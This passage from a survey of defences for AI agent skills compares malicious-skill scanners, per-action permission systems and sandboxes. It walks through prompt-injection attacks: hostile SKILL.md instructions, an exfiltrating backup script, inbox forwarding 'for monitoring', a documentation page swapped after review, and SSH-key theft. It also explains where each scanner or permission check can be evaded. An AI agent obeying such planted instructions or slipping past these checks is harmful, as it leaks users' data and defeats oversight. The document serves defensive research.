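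The paper's tests do not settle the matter. Bhardwaj followed ten constructed skills over 20 time steps and found no violation of monotonicity, which confirms that the code follows the formula. A second test scored the same ten skills with 100 random sets of weights. The standard deviation averaged 13% of the mean score, with a reported range of 7% to 17%. But the paper also reports 25% or more for skills with mixed signals, which is outside that range.

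Neither test compares scores with what skills turned out to do. A useful test would score real skills using only data from before anyone had identified the malicious ones, then check whether the malicious ones scored lower than the rest. SkillFortify could not yet run such a test with all four signals, because it calculates scores mainly from its own analysis and a skill's declared metadata. If the provenance and community signals are zero for lack of data, no skill can score above 0.5.

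## How well checks before installation perform

Most skill scanners estimate whether a skill is malicious but prove nothing about its permissions. A useful scanner needs high recall and a low *false-alarm rate*, the share of benign skills it flags.

### Three kinds of scanner

A fixed-pattern scanner checks a skill's files against a list of suspicious patterns. In its static mode, NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for signs such as risky commands, credential handling and typical prompt-injection phrases. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per skill. But a command that downloads a program can look the same in a legitimate installer as in a trojan, and pattern matching cannot determine whether the command suits the skill's purpose.

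A language-model judge can consider a skill's purpose. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the text of each skill's SKILL.md, cut off at a fixed length, with a prompt that defined malicious behaviour and distinguished it from authorised security work. The model returned a verdict and a probability. This cost several dollars per 1,000 skills.

The word classifier that Wang and colleagues tested reads only SKILL.md and learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in malicious skills. It does not work out what a sentence means, so it can learn a collection's writing style as easily as the signs of an attack.

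Some products combine methods. Cisco's Skill Scanner, for example, can use patterns alone or add a language model.

### Testing scanners on skills that researchers ran

Guo and colleagues wanted the labels in MalSkillBench to be based on each skill's behaviour as well as on a reading of its text. A language model without its usual refusals wrote attacks into skills modelled on ordinary ones and listed the signs each attack should leave, such as a file opened or an address contacted. A programming agent then loaded each skill in an isolated container and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded network connections, file access and new processes for up to six minutes.

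A skill passed if the record contained an expected sign, or if a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave a confidence of at least 70% that an expected behaviour had occurred. Skills that failed were rewritten up to three times, and 3,214 of 3,757 candidates eventually passed.

This is good evidence for attacks in code, where the typical skill left seven matching signs, but weaker evidence for the 1,300 prompt-injection skills. Those left no trace in the system record, so GPT-5.4-mini judged the agent's reply instead, and a skill passed even if the agent noticed the attack and refused. Some of these skills may therefore never have misled an agent, though a scanner should still flag them because they contain hostile text.

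The malicious half of the benchmark also includes 703 skills from ClawHub and 27 from scanners' own test suites. The benign half consists of 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills. Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner configurations, including these five:

| Scanner | Method | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | False alarms among 4,000 benign skills | Recall, 703 ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
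| Sentry, full mode | Patterns and language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | At least 92% |
| Cisco, with language model | Patterns and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 87.9% |

Sentry found nearly every attack but also flagged almost a quarter of the popular benign skills. VirusTotal missed almost four in five attacks but rarely raised a false alarm. Its low false-alarm rate may be partly due to the choice of benign skills. They had all passed security screening by ClawHub, which works with VirusTotal, so any skills that VirusTotal would flag may already have been excluded.

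Several scanners did much worse on prompt injection than on code. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99.2% to 74.8%, and that of Cisco's pattern-only mode fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. The paper's abstract claims that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but this describes the other scanners better than Sentry, whose recall was 97.6% in the detailed results.

A scanner's score depends heavily on the test, as the last column of the table shows. VirusTotal recognised 99.3% of the 609 ClawHub skills that deliver malware but only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials. Guo and colleagues name Cisco and VirusTotal as the leaders on the ClawHub subset, but their figures for separate behaviours imply that Sentry caught at least 648 of the 703 skills, so VirusTotal was third at best. Their broader point still holds, because anyone who had tested only on ClawHub skills would have badly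 overrated VirusTotal.

The 703 skills come mostly from a few large campaigns, and two accounts are behind 81% of them. A single account is behind 78% of the 247 skills that target cryptocurrency. Guo and colleagues' collection method probably exaggerates this concentration. They started from published reports and then gathered other skills by the same accounts, so a prolific attacker could contribute hundreds of skills if reported and none if not. A high score on this subset mainly shows that a scanner recognises those campaigns.

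### Finding the passage that matters

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a detector based on the idea that a hostile instruction can work only if the model gives it weight. A small language model processes the whole skill, and the detector measures its *attention* to each paragraph, list item or code block, meaning how heavily the model weighs that passage. The detector then sends the five highest-ranking passages to a larger model, which checks whether any of them is malicious.

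In a laboratory test of 141 skills, the detector caught 11 of the 21 malicious ones (52.4%) and flagged none of the 120 benign ones. The attention step added only one detection, since the larger model caught 10 when it judged every passage. The step's clearer benefit is lower cost. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for an estimated $34, less than half the price of having the larger model read every skill in full.

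The marketplace scan is harder to interpret. The attention-based detector and a version that read each skill in full flagged 359 skills between them. Two reviewers confirmed 131 as malicious, judged 27 to be false alarms, classed 80 as offensive security tools and could not agree on the other 121. The paper reports a precision of 83% (131 of 158), which leaves out the security tools and the disputed cases. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359. The attention-based detector found 109 of the 131, but no one knows how many malicious skills both versions missed.

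Etteib and colleagues also compared their detector with other scanners on 65 malicious and 13 benign skills from the reviewed group. Their detector caught 62 of the malicious skills, while SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10, but it also flagged 7 of the 13 benign ones. The comparison is biased towards the new detector because skills entered the group only after one of its two versions had flagged them.

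SkillLite, built by Ou and colleagues, reads the whole package, including scripts and configuration files. Fixed analysers first collect suspicious actions and the code around them. A language model small enough to run locally then infers the skill's purpose from SKILL.md and checks whether the actions fit it. Recall on SkillTrustBench, a collection of complete skill packages, fell from 96.1% to 29.2% when the researchers removed the step that infers the purpose.

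| Test of SkillLite | Malicious skills | Benign skills | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| Skills confirmed by Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 | 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% |

The false-alarm rate is nearly the same in all three tests. Recall is lowest on the 157 skills that real attackers published, but one template produced 85 of them, so this result depends heavily on how SkillLite handled that template. Ou and colleagues attribute most of the misses to suspicious actions that seemed consistent with the skill's stated purpose.

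### New attacks and new collections

A scanner in use will encounter attacks and benign skills unlike those in its training data. MaliciousSkillBench can test scanners on both. Wang and colleagues built it from 13 public sources, removing duplicates and skills with conflicting labels, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They divided these into training and test sets in three ways. The first split is random, so near-copies of one attack can appear in both sets. The second keeps each *family* of similarly built malicious skills in one set. The third reserves all skills from three of the sources for testing.

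The word classifier's macro-F1 was 0.932 on the random split, 0.916 on unseen families and 0.665 on unseen sources. On unseen sources it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also wrongly flagged 62.4% of harmless ones, up from 9.4% on the random split.

Huang and colleagues used the second and third splits to test SkillScreen, a trained classifier built on a small language model with about two billion parameters. It reads SKILL.md and returns a single score for how malicious the skill seems. The unseen families comprised 1,500 malicious and 447 benign test skills, and the unseen sources 839 and 545. At default settings, the results were:

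| Scanner | Unseen families: recall | Unseen families: false alarms | Unseen sources: recall | Unseen sources: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| Word classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| SkillSpector, static mode | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

On unseen sources, the trained classifiers (SkillScreen and the word classifier) raise many more false alarms, while the GPT-5.5 judge raises few but misses more than half of the attacks. Huang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to a lack of variety among the benign training skills. Of the 169 benign skills used to set SkillScreen's threshold for that test, 165 came from SkillTrustBench.

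The benign test skills are not very varied. Of the 545, 455 come from a collection about security tools and naturally mention passwords, exploits and attacks, so false-alarm rates on ordinary office or programming skills could be much lower. The other 90 come from SkillFortifyBench, where a program filled in one template to make both the benign and the malicious skills. Some of these differed only in whether a command displayed disk space or deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the benign ones.

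SkillScreen also depends on the evidence being in SKILL.md. When Huang and colleagues moved the commands from 200 malicious skills into separate scripts and made the remaining text neutral, recall at the default setting fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. They built another version that reads the supporting files.

### What a reviewer receives

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 skills, 1 in 100 of them malicious, and a scanner has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The scanner's rates are close to SkillScreen's on unseen families.

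| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The reviewer receives 590 flagged skills, of which 95 are malicious, so about five in six flags are false alarms. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing them would take 98 hours. The scanner is still useful, since the reviewer can find 95% of the attacks by reading 6% of the skills. But a marketplace that automatically blocked every flagged skill would reject 495 harmless ones.

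The false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall. If attacks were rarer, with only 0.16% of skills malicious (the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on two registries), about 3% of the flags would be correct.

Raising recall also adds a lot of review work. Huang and colleagues estimate that at 99% recall SkillScreen flags about 21% of benign skills, which gives a precision of 4.5% when 1% of skills are malicious. In the example, the reviewer would have to read nearly 2,200 skills to find 99 attacks. That is about 1,600 more skills than with the first scanner, to find four more attacks.

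### Why SkillFortify does not fit into a ranking

SkillFortify's published F1 of 96% is not directly comparable with Sentry's 88.6% on MalSkillBench, because SkillFortify was tested on its own benchmark and the choice of test can change a score greatly. In static mode, SkillSpector detected none of the malicious skills from unseen sources in Wang and colleagues' test, 47.8% of those in MalSkillBench and 86.7% of those in SkillTrustBench. The three tests also differed in how much of each skill the scanner could read and in what counted as a detection.

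Reported scores for the same scanner on the same benchmark can differ. Guo and colleagues report 35.6% recall for Cisco's pattern-only mode on MalSkillBench, while Ou and colleagues report 25.7%. Neither group explains the difference, which could come from the scanner's version or settings.

Wang and colleagues tested SkillFortify and SkillScreen on the same skills from unseen sources, and SkillScreen had higher recall and fewer false alarms overall. But which tool did better depended on the source. SkillFortify flagged none of the 90 benign skills from its own benchmark, while SkillScreen flagged them all, but SkillFortify did much worse than SkillScreen on the security tools.

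A ranking would also treat SkillFortify's permission check as a malware detector. If the check flagged a benign skill because its permission declaration was outdated, a malware benchmark would count that as an error, even though the check had worked as intended.

### The gap between checking and use

All these scores come from tests on files that stay the same, so they don't account for changes made after review. In June 2026, after its skill had passed review, the security firm AIR replaced the documentation page that the skill relied on. The Next Web reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill as safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

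AIR has a commercial interest in that figure, since more than 20 companies use its platform for protecting agents, according to SiliconANGLE. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the parts of the story that left public traces. The skill's file, the request to add it to a public code repository and the review of that request were on GitHub, and the file was still available there in September. These traces confirm how the skill was published but not how many agents followed it.

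Hoppe finds that, apart from the address, an honest author could have written the same instructions, and concludes that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a scanner that looked up the address could have detected that it did not belong to Google, whose design tool the skill claimed to use.

There was no malicious text to detect at the time of the review, so better detection would not have helped. Running the skill in a container, as Guo and colleagues did, would have shown an agent following genuine documentation. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, in which a system relies on the result of an earlier check that may no longer hold.

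Repeating the scan shortens the gap, but with a weekly scan a changed page could still go unnoticed for up to a week. Etteib and colleagues intend their detector to inspect a skill in under a second, just before the agent loads it. That could catch a late change to the skill's own files, such as the one to the Paperclip clones. It would still miss a page that the agent fetches after loading the skill. A check on that page has to run after the agent reads it and before the agent acts on it.

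## Enforcing permissions on each action

*Mediation* means checking every action against a policy before the action takes effect. The check does not depend on when a hostile instruction arrived, so it can stop one that appeared after the last scan. Bhardwaj specifies such a check for SkillFortify. Let req(a) = (r, ℓ) be the lowest capability that an action a needs, such as (filesystem, READ) for opening a spreadsheet. A skill s may perform a only if

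ℓ ⊑ Cap_D(s)(r)

where Cap_D(s)(r) is the access level that s declares for the resource r. Otherwise the sandbox denies the action and records a security finding.

A called skill may have no more authority than its caller, so authority can shrink along a chain of calls but never grow. If a research skill that declares only (filesystem, READ) calls a helper that declares (network, READ), the helper must either run without network access or not run, and the paper doesn't specify which. An author who wants the helper to work must also declare network access for the research skill, even if that skill never uses the network directly.

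Under Bhardwaj's runtime theorem, no action exceeds a skill's declared capabilities if the sandbox meets three conditions: skills have no access except through capabilities, nobody can forge a capability, and the sandbox checks every action. Bhardwaj calls this a design theorem because SkillFortify has no such sandbox yet. The conclusion nearly repeats the third condition, so the hard part is building a sandbox that meets it. The sandbox would have to check a script's own file and network access as well as the command that starts the script.

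### SkillGuard's manifest and session policy

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for existing agents. The system relies on hooks, which are points where an agent program can run an outside command, such as at the start of a session or just before a tool call. Any agent with suitable hooks can use SkillGuard without changes to its own code.

SkillGuard builds a session policy from the workspace's default rules, the manifests of the skills the agent loads, and the user's approvals. Each entry names a permission, such as `READ_FILE` or `POST_WEB`, and one of three effects: allow, confirm or deny. An entry can also have a priority, which settles conflicts, and constraints, such as a limit to files in the workspace.

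Agents use different names for similar tools, so SkillGuard first translates each tool call into one of its own permissions. It then looks for an entry that matches the permission and has constraints that fit the call. "Allow" lets the call proceed and "deny" stops it. "Confirm" lets the user allow the action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. A session approval keeps the constraints of the original entry, so approving edits in the workspace does not approve edits elsewhere on the disk.

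When no entry matches, SkillGuard asks the user according to one passage of the paper and blocks the action according to another. If users tend to approve whatever they are asked to, asking would let through most of the actions that blocking would stop.

Pan and colleagues distinguish two planes on which a skill acts. The *context plane* is what enters the model's context, such as instructions, retrieved documents and stored memories. The *action plane* is what the agent does, such as changing files, running commands or contacting websites. SkillGuard covers part of the context plane by requiring permission to load outside content. Once that content is in the context, SkillGuard does not restrict how it influences the model and can only check the tool calls that follow.

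The permissions cover 21 kinds of object in eight groups, from files and passwords to cameras. To test this vocabulary, two of the researchers read 1,260 skills from a marketplace and listed the resources that their instructions told an agent to use. They found such instructions in 784 skills, and 1,407 of the 1,408 resources they listed fitted one of the 21 kinds. The vocabulary therefore covers almost every resource the skills use, but the test does not show that the names are specific enough. For instance, `POST_WEB` covers sending data to any website.

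### One shell command

Suppose an agent is editing a Word document with a skill whose manifest lets it read files and run commands but not send data to the web. Someone has added a sentence to SKILL.md that tells the agent to run `file_backup.py`. The script uploads the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard handles the command in five steps:

1. The model requests the command, and the agent's hook passes the request to SkillGuard before anything runs.
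2. SkillGuard translates the request into the permission to run shell commands, which the session policy allows.
3. A separate language model with read-only access examines the command and the script, and lists the permissions they need. The script sends a web request, so the list includes `POST_WEB`.
4. SkillGuard compares the list with the session policy and finds no entry for `POST_WEB`.
5. SkillGuard blocks the command, and the script never starts.

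SkillGuard also blocks the command if the language model's analysis fails. This is stricter than a rule that accepts any command from a skill with shell access, but it relies on a model to interpret a script that the attacker may have written. The model could overlook an operation, and a script might fetch the rest of its code only after the check. The comparison in step 4 follows fixed rules, but its result depends on the model's list of operations, and Pan and colleagues don't report how often that list is complete.

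### Results on SkillInject

SkillInject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, pairs harmless skills with copies that contain a hostile instruction. In a *contextual* injection, the instruction looks like a natural part of the work, such as a backup step. An *obvious* injection makes no such effort. Pan and colleagues ran 50 cases of each type on three agents, with and without SkillGuard:

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded, of 50 | Obvious attacks that succeeded, of 50 |
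|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| All three | 53 → 31 (35.3% → 20.7%) | 55 → 27 (36.7% → 18.0%) |

SkillGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Of the 58 attacks that still succeeded, 45 were against Gemini CLI. So few attacks succeeded against Claude Code even without SkillGuard that its results provide almost no evidence of how well SkillGuard works. The researchers attribute this low success rate partly to Claude Code's caution and partly to its failure to finish some complex tasks, including their harmful steps.

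The 50 cases probably cover fewer than 50 skills, although the paper describes them as 50 skills. It reports 171 permission entries in total and an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 skills. If several cases share a skill, one omission in that skill's manifest can change several results.

Two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the harmless versions of the skills, and SkillGuard used the same manifests after the hostile instructions were added. The test therefore represents an attacker who can alter an honest author's skill but not its manifest. The ClawHavoc publishers wrote their own skills and could have declared every permission they needed, so the results don't show how well SkillGuard would work against them.

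In the runs with contextual injections, SkillGuard also reduced the number of cases in which the agents completed the user's legitimate task, from 108 of 124 to 100. The whole loss came from Codex, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it. That is a decrease of almost 20 percentage points, though the researchers call it slight. They suggest that some manifests omitted permissions that Codex needed. They did not measure task completion on clean skills, so the effect on everyday use is unknown.

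Token use rose by 24.7% on average. Codex's average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds because it tried new plans after a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop instead, and its average fell from 338 to 193 seconds. A shorter run is not necessarily an improvement if the agent also gave up on the user's task.

Pan and colleagues found that the attacks that got through typically used permissions the manifest had already granted. In one case, an email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The skill needed the same permissions to send ordinary email. In another, the agent received an injected instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document it was already supposed to edit, so SkillGuard had no missing permission to report.

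### Removing excess actions from a skill

A manifest describes everything a skill may ever do, which is often more than a single request requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a real skill, `deep-work`, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the agent only needs to read local records and display the result, but the skill also includes instructions to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history.

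Wu and colleagues define an action a as over-privileged for a request p if

type(a) ∈ T and (not Auth(a, p) or Unnec(a, p))

T is a set of sensitive action types, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. Auth(a, p) means the request authorises the action, and Unnec(a, p) means the agent could complete the request without it. Sending a report to Telegram is over-privileged if the user asked only for a chart, but not if the user asked the agent to share the report there.

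SkillScope applies this definition in five steps:

1. It builds a graph that connects the instructions in SKILL.md with the operations in the scripts.
2. A language model marks the actions that do not fit the skill's stated purpose, or that fit it only for some requests.
3. A language model writes requests that should lead the agent to each marked action, with small test files where the task needs them.
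4. SkillScope runs each request in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the marked action disabled. A language model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it.
5. SkillScope rewrites the skill so that the agent should perform the action only when the user's request calls for it. It may also split a script into separate parts for this purpose.

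On 200 skills labelled by people, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, and it reported excess actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. A manual check of 300 of these reports suggests that about 94% are correct. The 9.6% includes skills whose honest authors wrote overly broad instructions, so it is not a malware rate.

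The researchers next tested the rewritten versions of the 95 skills. The original versions had 472 detected cases in which an action was excessive for a particular request. Rewriting reduced these to 54, a drop of 88.6%, but 13 of the 95 skills still performed excessive actions. These figures exclude another 35 cases in the labelled skills that SkillScope had failed to detect. Including them brings the original total to 507 and lowers the reduction to about 82%.

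The 95 rewritten skills also worked in four commercial agents. Of 279 excess actions in the original skills, 34 remained in Claude Code, 29 in Codex, 38 in Cursor and 27 in Trae. The starting figure of 279 is the same for every agent and matches the number from SkillScope's own detection test. Four agents are unlikely to perform exactly the same number of excess actions, so the researchers may have reused that number instead of measuring it for each agent.

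Agents completed all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills, but only 144 when the excess actions were simply deleted, because some requests need an action that is excessive for others. SkillScope had also triggered 249 sequences of actions while looking for excess permissions, and the two sets appear to be the same. If so, the test used requests that had helped to shape the new conditions. Requests that SkillScope had never processed would be a harder test.

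SkillScope's main weakness is that it adds each new condition as a sentence in SKILL.md. If the model ignores that sentence, no other software stops the action, so SkillScope makes misuse less likely but does not provide mediation. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked a condition surrounded by other complex instructions. Rewriting the skill also changes its hash, so any signature by the original author no longer matches. A marketplace that adopted SkillScope would have to sign the new version itself.

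### Policies on tool calls and on MCP servers

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) present Progent as a general defence for agents. It checks both the name of the tool an agent calls and the arguments the agent gives it. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. Progent's rules are more specific than SkillGuard's permissions because they can distinguish a message to Alice from the same message to a stranger.

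A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, P′ allows nothing that P did not. A logic solver checks this condition. Suppose the policy lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone, and the agent then learns that the user's account is called Alice. Progent can restrict the recipient to Alice without approval. If an email then instructs the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider, the language model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email, but this change would widen the policy, so it requires approval. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*.

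*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and hostile text in a tool's result could trigger an update that loosens the policy. The solver addresses the second problem, but only if someone rejects the looser policy.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. In both tests, Shi and colleagues had the system accept every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the improvement came from the policies the language model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. These results support task-specific policies more than monotonic confinement.

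Neither benchmark tests skills, which pose another problem for Progent. It trusts the user's request and treats everything the agent reads afterwards as possibly hostile. But even a legitimate skill includes instructions to use tools not mentioned in the request, so following it would often require expanding the agent's permissions. Progent also checks only the text of a shell command, not what a script does once the command runs it.

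*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts each MCP server by running it in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. The server's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user narrows these to particular folders and addresses. The container enforces these limits on the server's code, whatever the agent asked the server to do.

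One malicious server that Bühler and colleagues describe appears to contact Google Maps but assembles a different address from a list of numbers while it runs. A text search for addresses and SkillFortify's static check would both miss this. AgentBound would refuse the connection because the address is not on its list of allowed addresses. But the container installs the server's package before it applies the network limits, so a hostile package that runs code during installation might be able to use the network.

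Language models can reduce the work of writing manifests. Bühler and colleagues used them to generate manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the results to the servers' developers. Of the manifests whose developers replied, 80.9% were correct without changes. The checks added an average of 0.6 milliseconds. But AgentBound governs servers, not skills. A skill's instructions enter the model's context directly, and the agent commonly runs the skill's scripts through its own shell, outside any container that AgentBound manages.

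| System | Who sets the limits | What it restricts | What stops an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | Skill's author, workspace defaults and user | Tool calls, including what scripts appear to do | A hook before the tool call |
| SkillScope | An analysis of the skill under sample requests | Steps in the skill that a request does not call for | The model, if it follows the new condition |
| Progent | A language model, plus optional fixed rules | Tools and their arguments | A check between the agent and its tools |
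| AgentBound | Server's developer and user | An MCP server's files, network access and settings | A container |

### Several skills in one context

Bhardwaj's rule compares an action with the permissions of the skill that performs it. In practice, the model requests the action after reading the user's message and every skill it has loaded, and nothing in the request identifies the sentence that prompted it. SkillGuard keeps a single policy for the session. Each entry records which skill it came from, but the check described in the paper requires only a matching entry in that policy.

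The risk that one skill's file access combines with another's network access, which SkillFortify's separate checks miss, therefore remains at runtime. If the agent has loaded `sheet-summary` and a publishing skill that may send data to the web, a hostile sentence in `sheet-summary` could tell the agent to upload a spreadsheet, and the publishing skill's permission would cover the upload. In Bhardwaj's notation, the limit on a resource r in a session with n skills becomes the join of their declared levels:

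Cap_D(s₁)(r) ⊔ … ⊔ Cap_D(sₙ)(r)

Each skill the agent loads can therefore expand what all the others are allowed to do. Limiting the agent to permissions that every loaded skill declares would prevent this, but it would also stop the publishing skill from publishing whenever `sheet-summary` was loaded.

A developer could instead run each skill in a separate sub-agent with its own context and policy. Every tool call would then come from a known skill. Shi and colleagues describe how to give each sub-agent its own Progent policy, but in their multi-agent test they used one policy for the whole group. Separate sub-agents must still exchange results, and a result could carry a hostile instruction.

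AgentBound identifies the server that carries out an action, but not the text that prompted the action. Bühler and colleagues describe a "puppet attack", in which one server's tool description steers the agent's use of another, benign server. In such an attack, it would be a mistake to blame the server that carried out the action.

Another approach is to decide whether to allow an action without knowing which skill was responsible. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that an agent's request is not authorised by whatever prompted it, whether that was a tool description, a hidden instruction or the user's own words. The check should examine the operation, the authenticated caller, the resource and the permissions that apply. A policy based on the user's task would block the upload in the example, whichever skill suggested it. This seems the most practical way to prevent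 harm when skills share a context, but it does not identify which skill the user should remove afterwards.

### Approval by habit

SkillGuard's rules require the user to decide on any permission in its "dangerous" category, so it could produce many of the requests that users tend to accept without reading. Pan and colleagues classified the permissions that marketplace skills need and placed 53% in that category and another 22% in "system", which covers operations such as changing the agent's own policy.

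The SkillGuard test approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared. The paper therefore calls its results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, since a real user might refuse some requests. That is true if SkillGuard blocks undeclared actions, as it did when it stopped `file_backup.py`. If it asks the user about them instead, as another passage in the paper describes, a user who approves everything would also approve that script's upload, and SkillGuard could do worse than in the test.

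Asking for approval less often would help. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates widened the policy and so needed approval. At that rate, an agent that updated its policy 50 times in a day would ask about three times. The rate could be higher with skills, since their instructions often introduce new tools.

Shi and colleagues also compared ways of handling these requests. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, and removed inappropriate rules, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. That person was specifically assigned to review policies, so this is a best case that may not hold for a busy user. Without a human reviewer, the safest setting was to refuse every expansion automatically, though this risks blocking tasks that need a new tool. A company could reasonably refuse expansions that send data out and reserve human review for a few exceptions.

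The wording of a request also matters. A user who sees only `python3 file_backup.py` has little information to judge it by, and the name suggests something useful. SkillGuard's analysis of the script could support a clearer request, such as a warning that the script sends data to the web and that the skill never declared this. A study with real users would be needed to test whether they refuse more often after such a warning.

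### Harm within granted permissions

Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent an attack that stays within the policy, and Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. More specific permissions reduce the problem by allowing fewer actions. After analysing the attacks that defeated SkillGuard, Pan and colleagues propose limiting each skill to particular websites. This would stop a skill from sending a document to an unknown server, but not the email attack they describe. In that attack, the agent forwards the inbox through the email service it uses for legitimate messages, so the website is already permitted.

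A rule about recipients would work better, both here and against the skill that blind-copied messages to an attacker. If the user asks the agent to send an invoice to one customer, Progent could block the forwarding by allowing only that customer's address in every recipient field. However, *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports that strict permissions derived from a reference solution can also block legitimate variations in a tool's arguments, such as those used in another valid way of doing the same task.

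A message to the correct recipient can still be unsafe. A hostile instruction could tell the agent to include a password in the invoice email, and the customer's address would still match the rule. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* identifies this as a limit of per-call permissions, which do not check for sensitive content sent to an authorised destination as an ordinary argument. Stopping such a leak requires knowing where the content came from, which labels on data can show.

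The altered document is even harder to catch, because the agent uses the right tool on the right file and no secret leaves the machine. SkillScope might find the problem before installation, since the instruction to replace certain words is a separate step in SKILL.md and the user's edit would succeed without it. But if the same instruction arrived in a web page during the task, SkillScope would have nothing to analyse before installation, and the change would pass a permission check as an ordinary edit.

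## Isolating the agent and tracking its data

A check on tool calls covers what the agent requests, but a script can open files and network connections without making a tool call. SkillGuard handles this by having a language model read the script first and predict what it will do. An operating-system sandbox needs no prediction, because programs have to go through the operating system to open a file or contact another computer, and it can refuse at that moment. Bhardwaj's formal model assumes a sandbox with no gaps, but real sandboxes have defaults and exceptions that an attacker can use.

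### A script that reads a key

Suppose an attacker has altered `summarise.py` in the spreadsheet skill. The script still counts rows, but it also reads the user's private SSH key and sends it to an address it assembles while running. The user has approved the Python command, so without a sandbox the theft succeeds.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a feature of Claude Code that makes the operating system limit the files and network addresses available to shell commands. The limits also apply to every process that a command starts. The feature is off by default. If the user has turned it on and left the other settings alone, the script runs as follows:

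1. It opens `sales.xlsx` in the project folder, which the sandbox allows.
2. It reads the SSH key. This probably succeeds too. In October 2025, Anthropic documented default read access to the whole computer except certain denied directories, and blocking the home directory is still something the user has to configure.
3. It tries to contact the unknown address. The sandbox holds the connection because nobody has approved that domain, and Claude Code asks the user about it. In automatic mode, a classifier model reviews the domains instead.
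4. If the user refuses, the key stays on the machine.

The network limit, rather than the file limit, therefore stops the theft. The user also learns more from a request to contact an unfamiliar address than from a request to run `summarise.py`.

The user can also block step 2 by denying sandboxed commands access to anything outside the working folders. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send SSH keys to an attacker, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, a command that can write anywhere could change a start-up file that an unrestricted program later runs.

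A list of allowed domains doesn't distinguish between accounts on the same service. If the list includes a file-sharing site, the script could upload the key to the attacker's account there. Anthropic warns that any set-up with network access can still leak data that the agent can read, so the safest list for `sheet-summary` is an empty one.

Li and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough for a skill, because the skills standard does not require the skill to state what it needs. This is fair for a skill that installs software or works with several online services, but too strong for a simple skill, since a user can see that counting rows requires no network.

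### Gaps around the sandbox

Several of Claude Code's defaults favour convenience over protection:

| Question | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
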